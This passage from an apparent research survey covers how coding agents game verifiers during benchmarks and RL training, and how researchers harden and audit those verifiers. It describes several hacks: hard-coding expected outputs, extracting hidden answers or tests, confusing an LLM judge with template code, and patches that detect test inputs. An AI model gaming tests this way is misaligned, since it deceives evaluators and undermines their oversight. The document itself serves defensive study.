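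In later work with newer models, Rajan produced a test for each of the 23 hackable SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, and in each case the reference solution passes the test and the hack fails it. This doesn't rule out the third kind of mistake. When Rajan ran similar tests on 437 accepted DeepSWE patches, they rejected 31, of which 12 were already confirmed as wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which could be wrong solutions or correct ones that the tests should have accepted.

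### Hardening verifiers in a loop

The audits in which agents cheated on command found several independent weaknesses in many tasks, so fixing one hack is often not enough. Zeng and colleagues automate repeated repair, using a weaker model to protect verifiers against stronger ones:

1. They move the verifier into a separate container and copy in only the files that the agent is supposed to produce. The agent can then no longer tamper with the verifier's programs.
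2. A "hacker", GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. A judge confirms that the result is a hack.
3. A "fixer" changes the verifier, the environment or the list of files to copy.
4. If the change passes three checks, the hacker attacks the new version, for up to 15 rounds.

The checks protect legitimate solutions. A reviewer model rejects changes that weaken the verifier or alter the task, the new verifier must accept every saved legitimate solution, and a new agent must solve the task from the original instruction alone. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 saved solutions but would have left out a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The new agent's run exposed the mistake, and the fixer restored the file.

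Zeng and colleagues tested the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with the stronger Claude Opus 5:

| Verifiers | Attack succeeds, no help | Attack succeeds, with known exploits | Attack succeeds, with the verifier's code | Ordinary runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the full loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
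| After the loop without the three checks | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The last row shows why the checks matter. Without them, the verifiers look more secure, but the pass rate of agents not told to cheat drops by about 20 points. With the checks, it drops by only about 2 points, and part of that drop could be hacks that the new verifiers stopped, because this column counts every pass as a success.

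The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% applies only to an attacker that has not seen the verifier. An attacker that has seen the verifier still succeeds in 63.1% of attempts, and the code of many public benchmarks is easy to find. The 102 tasks are also a favourable selection, because Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that Luna could solve and that had legitimate solutions to replay. The loop would be harder to apply to tasks that no model can solve yet, because it would have no new solution to use for checking a repair.

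### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators sometimes have to publish a score before anyone has closed the loopholes. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the human working time of software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

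The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly. This is probably too harsh, since Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved at least half of the tasks whose answers it looked up in Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro. Counting the runs as successes assumes that the model always could have, and gives an estimate far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

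Re-scoring cannot show how well the model would have done without cheating, because a run in which it cheated contains no honest attempt to grade. Someone would have to close the loopholes and run the model again. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so a rerun with clearer rules might give a different result even with the same loopholes.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

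## Checking environments and data used for training

Maintainers who repair a benchmark can re-score the old runs or run the agents again. A model trained on a faulty task is harder to correct, because its weights have already changed and the surest remedy is to retrain it. Training can also make a rare hack common.

### When the verdict is a reward

Suppose an agent hard-codes the expected list in one out of every 1,000 attempts at the billing task and tries an honest repair in the rest. The hard-coded list always passes, and a share *s* of the honest attempts pass. As a simple model of training, let each round multiply the weight of a behaviour by 1 plus its average reward. The ratio of hacks to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 2/(1 + *s*) per round, and hacks make up half of all attempts after ln 999 / ln(2/(1 + *s*)) rounds:

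| Share of honest attempts that pass | Rounds until half of all attempts are hacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | Never |
| 90% | About 135 |
| 50% | About 24 |
| 10% | About 12 |
| 0% (unachievable task) | About 10 |

In this model, training makes a hack more common only where honest attempts sometimes fail, and the hack spreads fastest where they always fail. Real agents also get better at solving tasks honestly as they train, which slows the hack's spread, but they can't improve this way on an unachievable task. If the agent never happens to try the hack, training can't reinforce it.

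When a training program compares several attempts at a task, it often reinforces each one according to its reward minus the group's average. If all eight attempts at an unachievable task fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one of the eight hacks the verifier, it gets +0.875 and each of the seven honest attempts gets −0.125, so training encourages the hack and discourages the honest work.

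Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often the reward went only to wrong answers. Zhang trained small coding models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, using about three tests per problem as the verifier. Zhang also ran the same answers against a stricter set of about 100 tests per problem, which did not affect the reward. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any answer passed the verifier, depending on the model, every answer that passed it failed the stricter tests.

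Some faults that hardly matter in a benchmark become serious in training. Scaffolds often help a model past a malformed command by correcting it or returning a hint. If the run then passes, its reward reinforces the malformed command along with everything else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a likely example in *Arctic-SWE*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, repeatedly on 160 coding tasks. With a public training recipe that did not penalise malformed commands, reward rose to about 70% and then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. Giving zero reward to runs with invalid commands only delayed the collapse to the 42nd pass, apparently because the scaffold's parser repaired some malformed text before the check for invalid commands. A run that also checked the model's raw output never collapsed.

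### Warning signs during training

Training reward comes from the verifier, so it can't reveal the verifier's mistakes. Developers need a second measure that the training program doesn't optimise, such as a stricter verifier applied to the same attempts or a score on tasks kept out of training.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems, 26 types of verifier with a known weakness, and one secure verifier. It rewarded models using the weak verifiers and tracked how far that reward exceeded the secure verifier's. In the run it published, this gap grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests had missed. A growing gap is therefore a sign that the weak verifiers are passing incorrect programs, but someone has to read the runs to find out whether the agent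 is hacking.

A score on held-out tasks can also fall for reasons unrelated to the verifier. In a longer run by Liu and colleagues, the 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% after 250 updates and lost 8.6 points over the next 200, while training reward fell by only about 3% of its value. Their program retired a task once all eight attempts at it had passed, and then counted it as passed. When they retested a sample of the retired tasks, the pass rate was about 95% at update 350 and 85% at update 500. The model was forgetting tasks it no longer trained on. A larger 9B model trained on the same tasks scored about 97% at both updates. Re-running a sample of retired tasks takes little compute and can distinguish forgetting from reward hacking.

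A sudden change in a single task's pass rate is another reason to read its runs. If the rate jumps, the agent may have learned a skill or found a shortcut, and comparing runs from before and after the jump should show which. The comparison works best early, while hacks are still rare enough to stand out.

Watching for changes during training won't catch loopholes that the model uses from the beginning. In Zhang's main experiment, about 15% of rewarded answers failed the stricter tests in the first quarter of training, and the share was almost the same in the last quarter. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same kinds of wrong answer.

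Developers can look for these loopholes before training starts. Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and calculated the share of accepted answers that failed the stricter tests. This share predicted where false rewards would appear during training (Spearman's rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 training problems flagged by this measure, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

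The method needs a stricter set of tests, and it provides little information about problems that the untrained model rarely solves. Three problems, one for each model, looked clean but gave more than half of their rewards to wrong answers. Each estimate was based on one to four accepted answers.

*Tasks that always pass or never pass* teach the agent nothing under group-relative rewards, so retiring them saves computing time, but they are worth checking first. A task that never passes may be too hard or broken, and the methods for distinguishing the two apply here too. A task that always passes may have a weak verifier. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks with two sets of tests. By update 250, the program had retired 40.9% of the tasks as mastered with the original tests, but only 29.0% with strengthened ones. Much of the apparent mastery was probably false, although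 strengthened tests can also reject some correct work.

### An agent that learned to confuse its judge

The agent trained on the verifier from *Gaia2*, a benchmark of assistant work on a simulated smartphone, found its exploit in the search tasks. In these tasks the agent can look up anything, but the only expected action is a message giving the user the answer. An LLM judge compares that message with the reference answer, so one mistaken judgement is enough for a false pass.

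In one published example, the user wanted to know which contact they had the most calendar events with. The agent's message announced a result, but instead of a name it gave a long string of nested template code that seemed to describe how to find one. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no answer.

*Gaia2* applied the same check on the style of the agent's messages to every task. The paper reports that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments, but gives no figures. With longer training, the agent might still have found a way past the check, because any detector that feeds into the reward tends to become less useful as the agent learns to avoid it.

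The team also tested the verifier directly by altering the reference actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, then checking whether its verdict was correct. For the billing task, renaming a variable in the developers' fix should leave the verdict at "pass". Changing the fix so that it hands out only one leftover cent should change the verdict to "fail", but the billing verifier would still pass it.

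Such tests are quick to run, but they cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, and altered solutions may not resemble what agents really do. The team therefore also labelled 450 real trajectories by hand:

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaia2*'s verifier (exact checks, with an LLM judge for free text) | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| The same LLM, given all the actions and criteria at once | 72% | 53% | 83% |

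Precision here is the share of accepted runs that should have passed. The 99% precision is good for ordinary agents, but it may not hold for an agent in training. The labelled runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, and those models would have little reason to fill a message with template code. Training against the verifier pushes an agent toward runs that the verifier wrongly accepts. Developers who use a verifier as a reward should therefore label new samples of accepted runs throughout training.

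Rajan applied the same idea to scientific tasks, where the agent submits data instead of code. A program damaged the correct outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values. The verifiers for five tasks accepted some of the wrong outputs. One of these verifiers checked the number of rows and the smallest value in each table but not the locations, so it accepted tables in which the locations were not numbers. An attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and failed to hack any of them. Damaging correct outputs can therefore expose weaknesses that an attacker misses, although an agent in training might also miss them.

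### Wrong answers in released training data

Developers often collect many recorded runs, keep those the verifier passed, and fine-tune a model to imitate them. If the verifier passes a run by mistake, the model is trained to imitate that run too.

Rajan audited three public collections of this kind by running each agent's patch and the reference solution on the same inputs, as in the audits of benchmark submissions. The first collection comes from SWE-smith, which makes coding tasks by inserting bugs into real projects. Its makers released 5,016 passing runs that they had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. Of the 3,973 patches that Rajan could extract, 280 matched the reference solution. Rajan then tested one of the remaining runs per task in 12 projects:

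| Result | Runs | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| The patch answers differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| It answers differently on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A language model judges the patch to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The drop from 19.4% to 6.9% depends on the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which dismissed 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, such as a different order or format, and left 18 undecided. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes Opus judged wrong were wrong, and judged another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only the fixes both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those either model did. No person labelled the cases, and models from one company wrote the test inputs and did all the reviewing. The 12 projects were also not a random sample.

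Some of the wrong fixes are clearly reward hacks. One patch skips the exact path the test checks. Another recognises the random numbers the test generates and returns answers from a table. Others look more like careless work, such as a login component that lost its security checks and a program that loads only 400 of 589 language modules. A model trained on these runs would learn from both kinds. The audit also found the opposite fault in 15 of the harmless cases, where the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did.

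The rates for the other two collections were lower:

| Collection | Runs compared | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (tasks from real project histories) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (released by NVIDIA) | 384 | 2.3% |

The collections can't be ranked by these figures because the checks differed. R2E-Gym's sample covers only five projects. The sample from Open-SWE-Traces covers 229 projects, but its runs had to fail a stricter series of reviews before Rajan counted them as wrong, so 2.3% is a lower bound. In two of the nine wrong cases from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same change to the project, so an agent could ignore the issue and still pass.

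After a second pass, Rajan had found 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's runs and had tests that catch the errors in 290 of them. Developers can use such tests to remove the bad runs or to grade new ones. Rajan did not train a model on the cleaned data, so the audit doesn't measure how much the wrong runs matter.

### How much harm faulty rewards do

Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little damage to training. But a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out. Two recent experiments compare training with weak tests and training with stronger ones, and their estimates of the harm differ.

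Zhang trained two copies of the same model on 250 MBPP problems, using the original tests to reward one copy and stricter tests to reward the other. Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the results and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The copy trained with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. On 292 problems kept out of training, the copy trained with stricter tests did better by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was negligible, and the upper bound also stayed below that limit in two other model families.

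That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 updates. Both copies improved by only about two points on the held-out problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been more than a third of that gain. The stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed them in the main experiment and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong code. Many of the others failed because the stricter tests rejected correct answers or used invalid inputs, so neither copy had an error-free reward.

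Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on full coding tasks. They started with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check, in which the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. An agent wrote plausible wrong patches and ran them against the tests. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the new ones.

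With the new tests, the model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates. With the original tests, it never scored above 55.5% in 350 updates. The untrained model scored 47.4%, so weak tests may have reduced its gain by almost a third. However, all of these tasks originally had weak tests, while an ordinary collection would have a mix of weak and strong ones. Most of the paper's comparisons also rest on a single training run, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the gap.

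In a second experiment, the same model learned more from 7,500 tasks that passed the full audit than from 7,500 that passed the usual check but failed the audit. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering a mixed collection, in which some tasks would already pass the audit.

The two studies differ in model size, length of training, type of task and share of weak tests, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Weak tests may do little harm when the model is learning little. On the present evidence, strengthening tests is worthwhile for coding agents, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

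Both experiments mostly concern wrong answers that look like honest attempts. Whether training spreads deliberate hacks depends partly on the model. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, across many training set-ups unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the new weaknesses in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. When asked to look for hacks, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so the two models were about equally able to hack.

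A more serious possibility is that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks will also misbehave elsewhere. Rajan and Zhang both cite a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that reward hacking learned in production training can generalise to broader misalignment. Zhang points out that the wrong answers in the MBPP experiment don't involve cheating, and cheating may be what causes this effect. If so, rewarding a half-repair of `split_bill` would mostly teach poor arithmetic, while rewarding a hard-coded list could also teach the model to cheat. Zhang's experiment was not designed to test that difference.
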